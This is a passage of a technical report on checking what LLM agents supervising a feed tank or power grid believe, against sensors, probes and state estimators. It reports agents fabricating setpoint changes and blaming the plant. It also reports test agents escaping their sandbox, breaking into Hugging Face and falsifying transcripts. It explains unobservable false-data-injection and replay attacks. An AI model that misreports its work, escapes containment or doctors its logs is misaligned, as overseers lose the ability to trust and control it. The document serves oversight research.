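The pooled answers included most of the components, but also many wrong ones and duplicates. Checking removed many of these, along with some of the correct answers. The feed tank has five such components: the transmitter, two flow meters, the switch and the valve. If a model has an 81% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all five only about 35% of the time. If it misses the switch, every later step of the analysis will leave the switch out too.

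Chen and Fleming then compared two ways of listing unsafe control actions. The models named about four per patent when asked for an exhaustive list. The average rose to 111 when a program worked through every combination of components and types of unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that software should generate the list, but the larger number counts combinations and doesn't show how many are real hazards. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Chen and Fleming say the performance they measured falls short of what safety-critical work requires.

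Tetteh and colleagues' tool divides the work similarly. The software creates a slot for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. In July 2026 they published an STPA of the tool itself, because a tool that drafts safety analyses can also cause harm. The hazards they found include an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for running such tools, including pinning the model's version. Another 21 principles apply to the analysis the model writes, including one that every safety constraint must be testable.

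Those 21 principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest left the score at 1.05.

The evidence for the eight rules is weaker. Two strong models produced all eight when they analysed the tool, but their prompt already contained the rules. Better evidence comes from two cheaper models, which raised an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs without the rules in their prompt.

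The number of unsafe control actions listed for the same tool also ranged from 48 to 248, depending on the model. No safety engineers independently scored the results, so it is unclear whether the longest list was padded or how many hazards the shortest ones missed.

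## Can we read what an agent believes about the plant?

Software can compare the feed tank level an agent states with the latest reading, but the agent could state 6.5 m and still order an inflow that makes sense only at 4.0 m.

Engineers can ask the agent to write down what it believes about the plant. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that estimates a belief from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads its input), or infer beliefs from the agent's commands. Written records are the most practical option, but an agent doesn't always act on what it writes.

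### A written state record

A state record lists each variable the agent relies on, with a value, a time, a source and a confidence level. Here is one for the feed tank at 10:30, half an hour after the transmitter stuck at 4.0 m.

| Variable | Value | Time | Source | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 4.0 m | 10:30 | Level transmitter | Confirmed |
| Inflow | 60 m³/h | 10:30 | Inflow meter | Confirmed |
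| Outflow | 40 m³/h | 10:30 | Outflow meter | Confirmed |
| Last command | Inflow 60 m³/h, accepted | 10:25 | Control software | Confirmed |
| Tank cross-section | 10 m² | 2 March | Tank drawing | Almost certain |
| High-level switch | Working | 2 March | Operator's message | Possible |
| Liquid density | No value | None | None | Unknown |
| Level at 10:35 | 4.17 m | 10:30 | Agent's calculation | Probable |

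The true level is 5.0 m, so the record is wrong, but an engineer can trace the error because the record shows that the level comes from a single transmitter and that the agent has no information about the liquid. The engineer can also check the forecast in the last row against the next reading.

The agent has to write the values itself before it chooses a command. If ordinary software copies a reading of 4.0 m from the data server, the entry reliably records the reading but doesn't show what the agent believes.

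The confidence labels come from a seven-step scale that *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used for agents in text games. In its instructions, "confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact directly on the current turn, and a direct observation always replaces any conflicting older belief. This works in a game whose descriptions are accurate, but in a plant it would give the highest confidence to a reading from a stuck transmitter. Engineers could instead reserve "confirmed" for values that two independent sources support.

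### Agents that keep their beliefs in the open

Agent-BRACE splits the agent into two models. One maintains the list of beliefs, and the other chooses the action from the goal, that list and the latest observation. Because the second model never sees the full history, anything it needs from earlier steps must be in the readable list. This is an advantage over an agent that writes a record but then acts on a long log also in its context.

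The games involved exploring rooms, finding objects and following recipes. Using a 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE won 79.3% of games on average, against 74.0% for the best competing method, although it did worse on the cooking games. Cutting the seven confidence labels to two lowered the average to 65.3%.

Singh and colleagues also measured the beliefs themselves, using another language model as the judge. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. By this measure, the labels were still less accurate than a constant 50%, although the paper describes 0.28 as below the 0.25 baseline.

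However, the measure is probably too harsh. It treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so an agent that admits it doesn't know is scored as if it were certain the claim is false. More than half of the claims labeled "unknown" were true, as were at least 95% of those labeled "confirmed".

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used ordinary software to track an agent's beliefs. The agent could ask where an object was and get a list of possible places with their probabilities. If an egg is equally likely to be in any of ten places and the agent finds four of them empty, the software gives each of the other six a probability of one in six. Together with a check for invalid actions, this helped all three language models on all three sets of text games, though the gains were small for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the two sets it had nearly mastered.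 Software that only recorded what the agent had seen helped less.

The researchers wrote the belief software by hand from the rules of each game, so they did not test its accuracy. They showed that an accurate belief helps an agent, but did not show that an agent can form one. A plant that copied this design would have a very readable estimate of the tank, but the estimate would come from the software, and the agent could ignore it.

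*EvoBelief*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), writes an agent's beliefs about how the environment responds as rules of the form "if this condition holds and the agent does this, that will follow." A rule can't influence decisions until it has passed independent tests, and later counterexamples can narrow or remove it. The system links each rule to its evidence and to the decisions it changed. On a set of household tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.1% of the time with the full system and 44.8% when learned rules were prevented from affecting its choices. The gap was smaller, 76.9% against 55.2%, when the agent also had a memory of earlier steps.

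EvoBelief checks the accuracy of its rules, but its main results are success rates, not measures of how accurately it represents the current situation. At the feed tank, it could plausibly discover that the agent had the wrong cross-section, because the level would keep rising twice as fast as the rule predicted. But a stuck transmitter could make a correct rule look wrong, because the reading would stay at 4.0 m when the rule predicted a rise.

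### Probing the activations

To build a probe for the feed tank, engineers would run the agent in a simulator thousands of times and save its activations, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, just before each command. They would then find the weights *w* and constant *b* that best predict the level:

estimated level = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Finally, they would test the formula on runs they had left out. The language model itself doesn't change.

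The best evidence comes from a study of games by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They tested three models whose weights are public, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three kinds of game:

- In a repeated game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and the model must infer the opponent's habits from past rounds.
- In a simplified poker game with three players and 20 cards, it must infer an opponent's card from the betting.
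- In *The Chameleon*, four players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and the model must infer the word or that player's identity.

The researchers compared a probe's readings with the model's answers to direct questions. The probe was more accurate for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

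A probe might infer a quantity itself instead of reading what the model inferred. To test this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. This predictor nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. It stayed near chance on quantities that took more reasoning, so the model had worked those out. The test matters for a plant because a probe that returns 4.0 m may only be picking up the number 4.0 from the prompt.

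The internal beliefs also became less reliable when they required more inference. When the model had to decide which of two types of opponent it faced, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time if the decision took one step of inference, but less than 65% of the time if it took two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. It also takes several steps to correct a level reading for the liquid's density and then combine it with the flows.

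Beliefs also became less coherent as games went on. Bayes' rule gives the right size for each change of belief between two explanations, A and B:

change in log-odds = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the models' actual changes correlated with this. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later became too small.

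An agent that updates its beliefs too little could be slow to notice a stuck level transmitter on the feed tank. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the transmitter works, and each unchanged reading is ten times as likely if the transmitter is stuck. After three readings, or 15 minutes, the odds should be even. An agent that shifts its log-odds half as much as it should needs six readings, and the level rises another half metre during the extra 15 minutes.

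The main problem with using a probe to detect drift is that it extracts the most accurate information it can from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information. In about 95% of the repeated games, a player who acted on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of those games, where chance is 50%. A probe at the feed tank could therefore report 5.0 m, worked out from the two flows, while the agent acts on 4.0 m. The difference would be a useful warning if someone compared the two figures, but anyone relying on the probe alone would be falsely reassured.

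Researchers also disagree about how readable these networks are. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire says that most neurons are readable, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. Both difficulties apply to an agent that supervises a plant.

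### Working back from the commands

A command is evidence of a belief if the observer knows how the agent turns beliefs into commands. Suppose that an agent orders 60 m³/h 90% of the time when it believes the level is below 6 m, and 30% of the time when it believes the level is higher. If both beliefs are equally likely beforehand, an order for 60 m³/h gives the lower one a probability of

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

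Even a perfectly consistent agent would reveal little this way, because 60 m³/h is as reasonable at 4.0 m as at 5.9 m. The models in the game study were far from consistent. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. An observer who didn't know about the effect of the labels would attribute the difference to a belief about the opponent.

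A good command doesn't prove that the agent's belief is correct. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, even though probes were least able to detect the opponent's type in its activations in that version. It may have chosen the right action without relying on a belief about the opponent's type.

Commands are more useful for checking the agent's written record. If the agent writes that the level is 6.5 m and leaves the inflow at 60 m³/h, either the record or the decision is wrong, and ordinary software can raise an alert without determining which.

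### Does written reasoning show why the agent acted?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not reveal what they believe. Citing research from 2023 and 2025, Sobotka and colleagues warn that it can be plausible yet have no causal connection to the computation inside the model. The cited research predates current models, but the game study includes some newer evidence. In 8.5% of games with two possible actions and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated belief.

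In that test, the researchers asked for the belief in a separate question, so the model did not need to use its answer. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the open models' choices much more than having the same information only in the activations, but it did not consistently improve them. An agent that writes down the level before choosing a command is therefore more likely to be influenced by it than one that explains its choice afterwards.

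Newer models may also report their beliefs better. The open models had to answer most questions in a single line, whereas GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason first. The two newer models' stated beliefs were considerably more accurate in almost every test, and they lost coherence more slowly. Outsiders can't compare these statements with the models' activations, because the vendors don't provide access to the activations.

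An agent may even tamper with its written reasoning. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated, all on a small scale. The incident is a good reason to store a plant agent's records where the agent can't change them, though it isn't evidence that a plant agent would tamper with them.

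### What a plant can get from a closed model

With a closed model, engineers can see the input text, the output text and the commands. That is enough to have the agent write a state record before every command and to test whether the record affects what it does. To run the test, engineers replay a saved decision with a much higher liquid level in the record. They should also change every other mention of the level, or the agent may take it from there. If the agent still commands the same inflow, the record did not affect that decision.

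To use a probe as well, the plant would have to run an open model on its own hardware. The best open models are some months behind the closed ones. Engineers would also need to revalidate the probe, and probably retrain it, whenever they changed the model.

Few utilities seem to have even the basic records. In October, Utility Dive's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted one expert as saying that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". This is only one person's judgement. Another Utility Dive article argues that if a security tool reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, most utilities can't explain why it dismissed the other 9,500.

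Saving only the agent's output would not solve this, because an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, configuration and policies, and the model may respond differently each time (Dvorackova, 2026, *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*). For each decision, the feed tank's audit record should therefore contain the complete input, the state record, the command, the model's version and settings, and any action by the checking software or the operator.

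Storage is not a serious obstacle. An input of 160,000 tokens takes up 0.64 megabytes at about four bytes per token, so the inputs for 288 decisions a day take up about 184 megabytes, or 67 gigabytes a year.

Access to the evidence is harder, because several companies may each hold part of it. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence it needs. A plant can save its own inputs and outputs, but it needs the vendor's agreement to learn when the model changed or to run the old version again. Even the investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model involved in the July break-in, so a plant should keep records that people can understand without querying the model.

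## Can the agent's belief be checked against the sensors?

An agent's state record can match the level transmitter when both are wrong. At the feed tank, both can show 4.0 m until the liquid overflows. A full check therefore involves three comparisons.

| Comparison | What it needs | What it catches at the feed tank | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief with reading | The agent's stated level and the latest reading | Notes that give 4.0 m while a sound transmitter reads 5.0 m | A stuck transmitter that agrees with the notes |
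| Readings with one another | Spare measurements and a physical law that links them | A level reading that stays at 4.0 m while more liquid enters than leaves | Faults that happen to agree |
| Readings with the plant | A separate inspection, such as a worker with a measuring tape | A transmitter and flow meters that are all wrong | Mistakes in the inspection |

Nobody can compare a reading with the plant directly, because every way of finding the true level is another measurement. This includes the worker's tape, though it is probably more trustworthy than the transmitter. Engineers use calibration, inspections and agreement between instruments to infer that readings match the plant.

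### Belief against reading

An agent's belief about a measured value can be checked with one subtraction, by comparing it with the sensor reading. The best evidence that agents need this check comes from *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), in which agents changed setpoints at a Korean research institute's working air-handling plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Two other language models then judged whether each factual claim the agents made was supported by the prompt or the tool outputs from the same turn. With the open model GLM-5.2, 24% to 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported. With gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant on every turn, the share was 4% to 19%.

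An unsupported claim can still be true, such as when the agent correctly remembers an earlier reading. One of the two judges was also gpt-5.6-sol itself, although their figures for each run agreed closely. But some of the claims were plainly false. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant both times.

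The plant's software recorded every command, so comparing the agent's reports with that log would have exposed the first false one. The target variable still reached its band in 12 of the 14 runs, so judging the agents by results alone would have missed much of the problem. In two runs, the software included the current readings in every prompt and re-prompted the agent when it answered without querying the plant. The unsupported share in those runs was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, but two fairly short runs are weak evidence.

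Other systems check where a number came from. When asked how much load a point on a test grid could take, the agent in *Grid-Mind* (2026) answered about 127 MW without running the calculation. The true limit was 3.9 MW. The system now scans answers for figures in units such as megawatts and flags those that no tool produced. This kind of scan can't detect when a tool's figure is wrong or when the agent miscopies it. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of agents in industrial workflows, gives the example of an agent that identifies a temperature of 32°C and then reports 52°C, an error that subtracting one figure from the other would reveal.

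An alert is useful only if an agent or a program acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent teams. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged some deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample includes only failures, so it omits runs in which an agent corrected itself. The results are still a good reason to let ordinary software act on a mismatch, for instance by matching the inflow to the outflow, instead of adding a warning to the agent's input.

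Some checks take time and labor, such as sending a worker to look at a valve, so a plant has to choose among them. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, rank an agent's beliefs by their importance to the task, their relevance to the next action, the time since the last check and the agent's uncertainty. They warn that uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because an agent can be confidently wrong. At the feed tank, this ranking might put the high-level switch first, since the agent relies on it and last received information about it on 2 March. Song and Cai tested the method in small artificial worlds where each check returned the true value, whereas a check in a plant returns a reading, which can be wrong.

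### Readings against one another

To catch the transmitter stuck at 4.0 m, software has to compare the level with the flows. It starts from the level reading at some earlier time, *z*(0), adds the liquid that should have accumulated since, and subtracts the result from the current reading:

residual = *z*(*t*) − [*z*(0) + (*q*ᵢₙ − *q*ₒᵤₜ)/*A* × *t*]

The expected rise is 2 m an hour, but the reading doesn't move, so the residual is −2*t*, with *t* in hours.

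Healthy instruments also produce small residuals. Suppose that each level reading has a random error of 0.05 m (one standard deviation), and that each flow meter has a constant but unknown error of typically 1 m³/h. The standard deviation of the residual in a healthy system is then

σ(*t*) = √(0.05² + 0.05² + (*t*/10)² + (*t*/10)²)

| Time since the transmitter stuck | True level | Size of residual | σ | Residual / σ |
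| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 min | 4.17 m | 0.17 m | 0.072 m | 2.3 |
| 10 min | 4.33 m | 0.33 m | 0.075 m | 4.5 |

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations catches the fault at the second check, 80 minutes before the liquid would reach the switch at 7 m.

The threshold also determines the false alarm rate. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the checks are independent, the error in a healthy system exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27% of checks. With 288 checks a day, that is about five false alarms a week, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A threshold of four standard deviations cuts this to about one every eight weeks and should usually still catch the stuck transmitter at the second check.

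The alarm doesn't show which instrument is faulty. If the level transmitter is stuck, the tank is filling and the agent should cut the inflow. But the three readings would be the same if the transmitter were working and the outflow meter read 40 m³/h when 60 m³/h was leaving. The level would then really be steady at 4.0 m, and cutting the inflow to 40 m³/h would lower it by 2 m an hour. A second level transmitter could distinguish the two cases.

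Slow errors are harder to catch because the uncertainty from the flow meters also grows, by about 0.14 m for every hour in the calculation. If the error in the level reading grows by less than three times that, or 0.42 m an hour, the residual would not be expected to reach the threshold of three, however long the software waits. This applies to the lighter liquid in the earlier example. The transmitter reports 80% of the true level, so when the level rises by 2 m an hour, it shows a rise of 1.6 m, and its error grows by 0.4 m an hour.

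In the final case, the outflow meter falsely reads 60 m³/h while the transmitter is stuck at 4.0 m. The level calculated from the flow readings is now steady and matches the transmitter's reading. The residual is therefore zero at every check, and the tank overflows after two hours.

### State estimation on a grid

Grid operators' state estimators run the same kind of test on hundreds or thousands of readings at once. In its simplest, linear form, a state estimator assumes

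*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, and *e* contains the measurement errors. The matrix *H* states what each meter would read for a given *x*. It depends on the physics of the lines and on how they connect.

A small invented example shows how this works. Lines A and B carry *x*₁ and *x*₂ megawatts to a town, and power losses are negligible. Each line has a meter, and two more meters measure the town's total supply, so

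*z*₁ = *x*₁ + *e*₁

*z*₂ = *x*₂ + *e*₂

*z*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*₃

*z*₄ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*₄

The true flows are 60 and 40 MW, and each meter's error normally has a standard deviation of 2 MW. The first town meter develops a fault and reads 112 MW instead of 100.

The estimator uses weighted least squares. It chooses the flows that make the following sum as small as possible, so accurate meters, which have a small σᵢ, count for more:

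*J* = Σ (reading*ᵢ* − fitted value*ᵢ*)² / σ*ᵢ*²

| Meter | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Normalised residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line A | 60 MW | 62.4 MW | −2.4 MW | 1.9 |
| Line B | 40 MW | 42.4 MW | −2.4 MW | 1.9 |
| Town, first meter | 112 MW | 104.8 MW | 7.2 MW | 4.6 |
| Town, second meter | 100 MW | 104.8 MW | −4.8 MW | 3.1 |

Here *J* is 21.6. If all four meters were healthy, *J* would follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom (the number of meters minus the number of unknowns) and would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time. *J* is above that threshold, so the estimator's check, called the chi-square test, indicates that at least one reading is bad.

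To find the bad reading, the software divides the size of each residual by that residual's expected standard deviation, which gives the normalised residuals in the last column. The second town meter works correctly, but its normalised residual also exceeds three because the faulty meter has pulled the fit away from the correct reading. Software such as *JuliaGrid* (2025) therefore removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual and repeats the calculation. Without the faulty meter, the remaining readings of 60, 40 and 100 MW fit perfectly.

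If the town had only the faulty meter, the test would still detect a problem, but all three normalised residuals would be 3.5. So, as at the feed tank, the operator would know that one of the three meters was wrong but not which one.

In practice, estimators solve nonlinear equations in a series of linear steps. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (Cooper, Bretas and Meyn, 2023) describes several conditions that weaken the tests. When several related readings are bad at once, their errors can partly mask one another. Some meters are "leverage points", which pull the fit so close to their own readings that even a large error leaves only a small residual.

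The matrix *H* can also be wrong. The software builds it from the reported positions of switches and circuit breakers. PSERC (2005), a US university research consortium, explains that if a breaker is open but recorded as closed, the estimator calculates the state of a network that differs from the real one. The line outage missing from MISO's data in 2003 at least kept the estimator from giving a usable answer. With a subtler error, the estimator can give a wrong answer that looks fine.

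### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

In 2009 three computer scientists proved that some errors can never show up in these tests, whatever the threshold. The proof by Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, takes only a few lines. The weighted least squares estimate is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* contains the weights 1/σ*ᵢ*². Suppose that an attacker adds an error *a* to the readings and chooses *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any list of numbers. The new estimate is

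(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. The estimate is wrong by *c*, and the residual contains no trace of it. In the example, an attacker who wants line A to appear to carry 10 MW more adds 10 MW to its meter and to both town meters. Starting from correct readings of 60, 40, 100 and 100 MW, the operator then sees 70, 40, 110 and 110 MW. They fit together perfectly because a real grid could produce them.

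On a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually plant a chosen error in one quantity by changing ten readings. The attacker must know the grid's layout and be able to alter those meters, two requirements that Liu and colleagues acknowledge are demanding. Their proof covers the linear model. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the full nonlinear equations. A residual measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set, so it can't reveal an error that turns one possible set into another. The paper also shows that an attacker can learn the pattern from past measurements, without the exact model of the grid.

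One defence is to protect some meters from tampering. If nobody can alter the meters on lines A and B, both entries of *c* must be zero, and no hidden attack is possible. In general, operators need to protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which means about 300 of the 1,122 on the test grid.

Two independent faults at the feed tank happened to make the transmitter and the outflow meter both indicate a steady level. Independent faults seldom produce such consistent readings, but consistency is much more likely when a common cause affects several instruments.

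### Quantities that the readings do not determine

A state is observable if it can be worked out from the readings. The two flow meters at the feed tank show how fast the level is changing but not the level itself, because flows of 60 m³/h in and 40 m³/h out are possible whether the level is 2 m or 6 m. If the level transmitter reports that it has failed, software can estimate the current level from the last good reading and the flows since then. With the errors assumed above, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 m after five hours, so the agent could continue for a while but not overnight.

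In the grid equations, a state is observable if the matrix *H* has full column rank, meaning that any change in the unknowns changes at least one reading. Transmission grids usually have more meters than this requires, but local distribution networks don't have enough. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to fill the gaps with "pseudo-measurements", or assumed values such as a street's typical demand at a given hour.

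Pseudo-measurements let the estimator calculate a voltage for every street, but an agent that receives these voltages can't tell which ones are based on meter readings. If a factory on one street shuts for the day, the estimate may still show its usual demand. The plant's software should therefore label each value as measured, calculated or assumed before passing it to the agent.

A test needs more readings than unknowns. With meters only on lines A and B, the estimator can fit any two readings perfectly, so the residual is always zero. Any error in a reading then becomes an error in the estimate.

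### Replayed readings and shared faults

An attacker can produce consistent readings without any equations by recording real ones and playing them back. The abstract in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders who replay security video while they work. If an attacker records the feed tank during a quiet hour, with the level at 4.0 m and equal flows, all three instruments will agree during the replay as well as they did during the recording. *DynaMark* (2025), which studies the controllers of industrial machine tools, finds that replayed measurements are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones unless the controller adds something the attacker could not have recorded.

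That addition is called a watermark. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) explains how the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the plant responds to it. A recording fails this check because it was made before the controller chose the signal. The method would also detect a data server that keeps sending an old block of readings by accident.

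The watermark signal disturbs the process, which makes control worse. In one worked example, *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) sets the watermark so that the control cost rises 40% above the optimum. At the feed tank, the level would have to move by about 0.21 m to stand out from the errors in two readings. To move it that far in five minutes, the software would have to change the inflow by about 25 m³/h. It could use smaller changes and average the response over many repetitions, but detection would take longer. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and designs the watermark and the controller together.

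How well a second transmitter protects against accidental faults depends on how often both fail together, and the best field data suggest that this is more common than engineers had assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among level, pressure, temperature and flow transmitters, they counted 112 dangerous failures that the equipment had not detected itself. Of these, 32 belonged to events in which a shared cause had affected several components. They suggest assuming that 15% of such failures have a common cause, compared with 6% in an earlier handbook.

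Suppose that each of two transmitters has a 1% chance of being in an undetected failed state at any moment. If their failures were independent, both would have failed 0.01% of the time. With a common-cause share of 15%, the figure is

0.15 × 1% + (0.85 × 1%)² ≈ 0.16%

which is about 16 times as high. The second transmitter still helps, but it cuts the risk by a factor of six, not a hundred. (Comparing the two would catch some of the joint failures, because two broken transmitters may give different readings.)

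The lighter liquid is worse in this respect. Two identical pressure-based transmitters would both read 20% low, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. A radar gauge measures the distance down to the surface, so the density would not affect it, but the plant would have to buy, calibrate and maintain a different kind of instrument. The plant should also avoid having one technician service both instruments on the same day, because the same mistake could then affect both. Hauge and colleagues list operation and maintenance among the main sources of common-cause failures.

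### Testing an agent's claims against a grid model

Engineers designed these tests to find bad measurements, but an agent may make a false claim from good ones. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) adapted the tests to that problem in a simulated rural network with voltage meters at 16 of its 97 medium-voltage buses. One program forecast demand and generation, a second estimated the voltages, and a very small language model dispatched batteries and limited the output of wind and solar plants.

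The software compares three voltages at each metered bus: the agent's estimate, the meter reading, and the value that a grid model predicts from the forecasts. It calculates the difference between each pair, which can help locate an error. For example, if the estimate differs from the meter reading but the reading matches the model's prediction, the estimating agent is probably at fault. A trained neural network combines these differences with others, such as the gap between the power entering the grid and the total that the forecasts imply.

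In the worst case without protection, a unit or scale mistake in the dispatcher's message pushed seven buses above the voltage limit, although every measurement was correct and no agent reported an error. With the checking software, the voltage stayed within the limit. At a setting that flagged 1% of error-free messages, the software caught 81% of the messages that contained planted errors or errors resulting from them.

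The physics contributed less than this result suggests. A general-purpose anomaly detector caught 77%, too close to the physical checks' rate for the difference to be conclusive. A method that reran the agents several times and compared their answers caught 86% when given the minimum size of error that counted. Rerunning did worse than the physical checks on voltage estimates and dispatch commands but better on forecasts, so Bahi and Masrur recommend combining the two methods.

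The remaining errors resembled those that ordinary residual tests miss. The software detected few of the old messages that were internally consistent, and it did not reliably detect slow drifts. It also flagged only 27% of the forecaster's own mistakes about demand, because a wrong forecast for one bus hardly affects the other readings at that moment.

Bahi and Masrur also let the software correct the dispatcher's commands over 16 simulated test days, and no voltage left its permitted range. A safety filter that adjusted every command without trying to detect errors also kept voltages in range, but it discarded 50 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 33 MWh for the checking software, so knowing when the agent was wrong had a real benefit. The results come from planted errors and a language model with under a million parameters, so they are weak evidence about how well the software would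 catch a large commercial model's mistakes.

### What no sensor measures

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be checked against a sensor reading. A sensor can show that a pump has stopped, but not why. In one of the test cases that Joo and Kim built from their plant's records, a drying unit's own automatic control had caused two unscheduled stops, which could easily be mistaken for a fault. In one trial, GLM-5.2 avoided this mistake by checking the record of control actions, which showed that nobody had commanded the stops.

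Sensors also can't detect what an operator intends to do. If an operator plans to divert the tank's outflow at noon, every instrument will read normally until noon. The agent has to learn of the plan from a message or a schedule, and software can check only that the message exists and hasn't expired.

Software can check the agent's forecast against the sensors only once the forecast time arrives. It can soon test a five-minute forecast of the level, but by the time it can test a forecast for the evening, the agent has already acted on it.

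Maintenance status is the most dangerous gap in what the sensors cover, because people may be inside the equipment. The aircraft crew in Leveson and Thomas's example could not have learned from a level or flow reading that a worker was standing in the path of the bomb bay door. At the feed tank, the agent believes the high-level switch works because of an operator's message from 2 March. A work permit or test record can confirm or contradict such a belief if someone keeps these documents up to date.

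Joo and Kim suggest recording such beliefs as explicit entries. Their description of the plant lists 42 measured or controlled points and 34 assumptions, which they define as anything "believed but not measured". Each assumption has a status that changes once someone confirms it. Each is also linked to every calculated quantity that depends on it, so engineers know what to recalculate if it proves wrong. For example, the assumed air pressure of 1013 hPa affects four calculated quantities. Joo and Kim did not test whether these entries improve an agent's decisions.

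One experiment tested where to keep the lessons operators had learned from past incidents. Agents earned full marks for naming the recovery step when a lesson about an oscillating drying unit was in the prompt, but only 41% when it was just in the operating journal, which they could search. In an earlier set of 80 diagnosis trials, agents used the journal search in only four. A plant should therefore put facts that its sensors can't supply directly into the agent's input, along with their source and date, because an agent often won't search for them.

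## What can catch an error that the sensor check misses?

Comparing readings can't reveal an error if the instruments show the same wrong value, or if no instrument measures the thing the agent is wrong about. Another safeguard can catch such an error only if it has information that the agent lacks. A level switch with its own sensor has such information, as does an operator who heard at the shift meeting that the liquid had changed, but a second language model that reads only the same log does not.

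*OperAItor* (2026) tested several checks on an agent's commands in 20 scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. One small model stopped the plant in 13 scenarios when nothing checked its commands, in 12 when the software first tried them on a digital twin, and in 15 when a language model judged them. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that the judge helped, and each decision with the judge took 164 seconds.

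With a more structured check, a small model started the standby pump within two and a half minutes in four scenarios where a single pump tripped. Without any check, it did nothing. The rejections may have steered the model towards a usable command. Such feedback can fix a badly formed command but not a wrong level reading.

### What a human supervisor has to know

A supervisor needs to understand both the plant and the agent, including which readings the agent uses and what nobody has told it. An operator at the feed tank may know that the new liquid is 20% lighter but not intervene, assuming the agent has this information too.

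A human supervisor can catch errors that the sensor check misses by using other sources of information. Enbridge's control centre learned of its burst pipe from an outside telephone call, and outside calls eventually alerted FirstEnergy's operators too. An operator can ring a colleague at the tank, read a work permit, or remember that the transmitter misbehaved last winter, but adds little by only watching the agent's screen.

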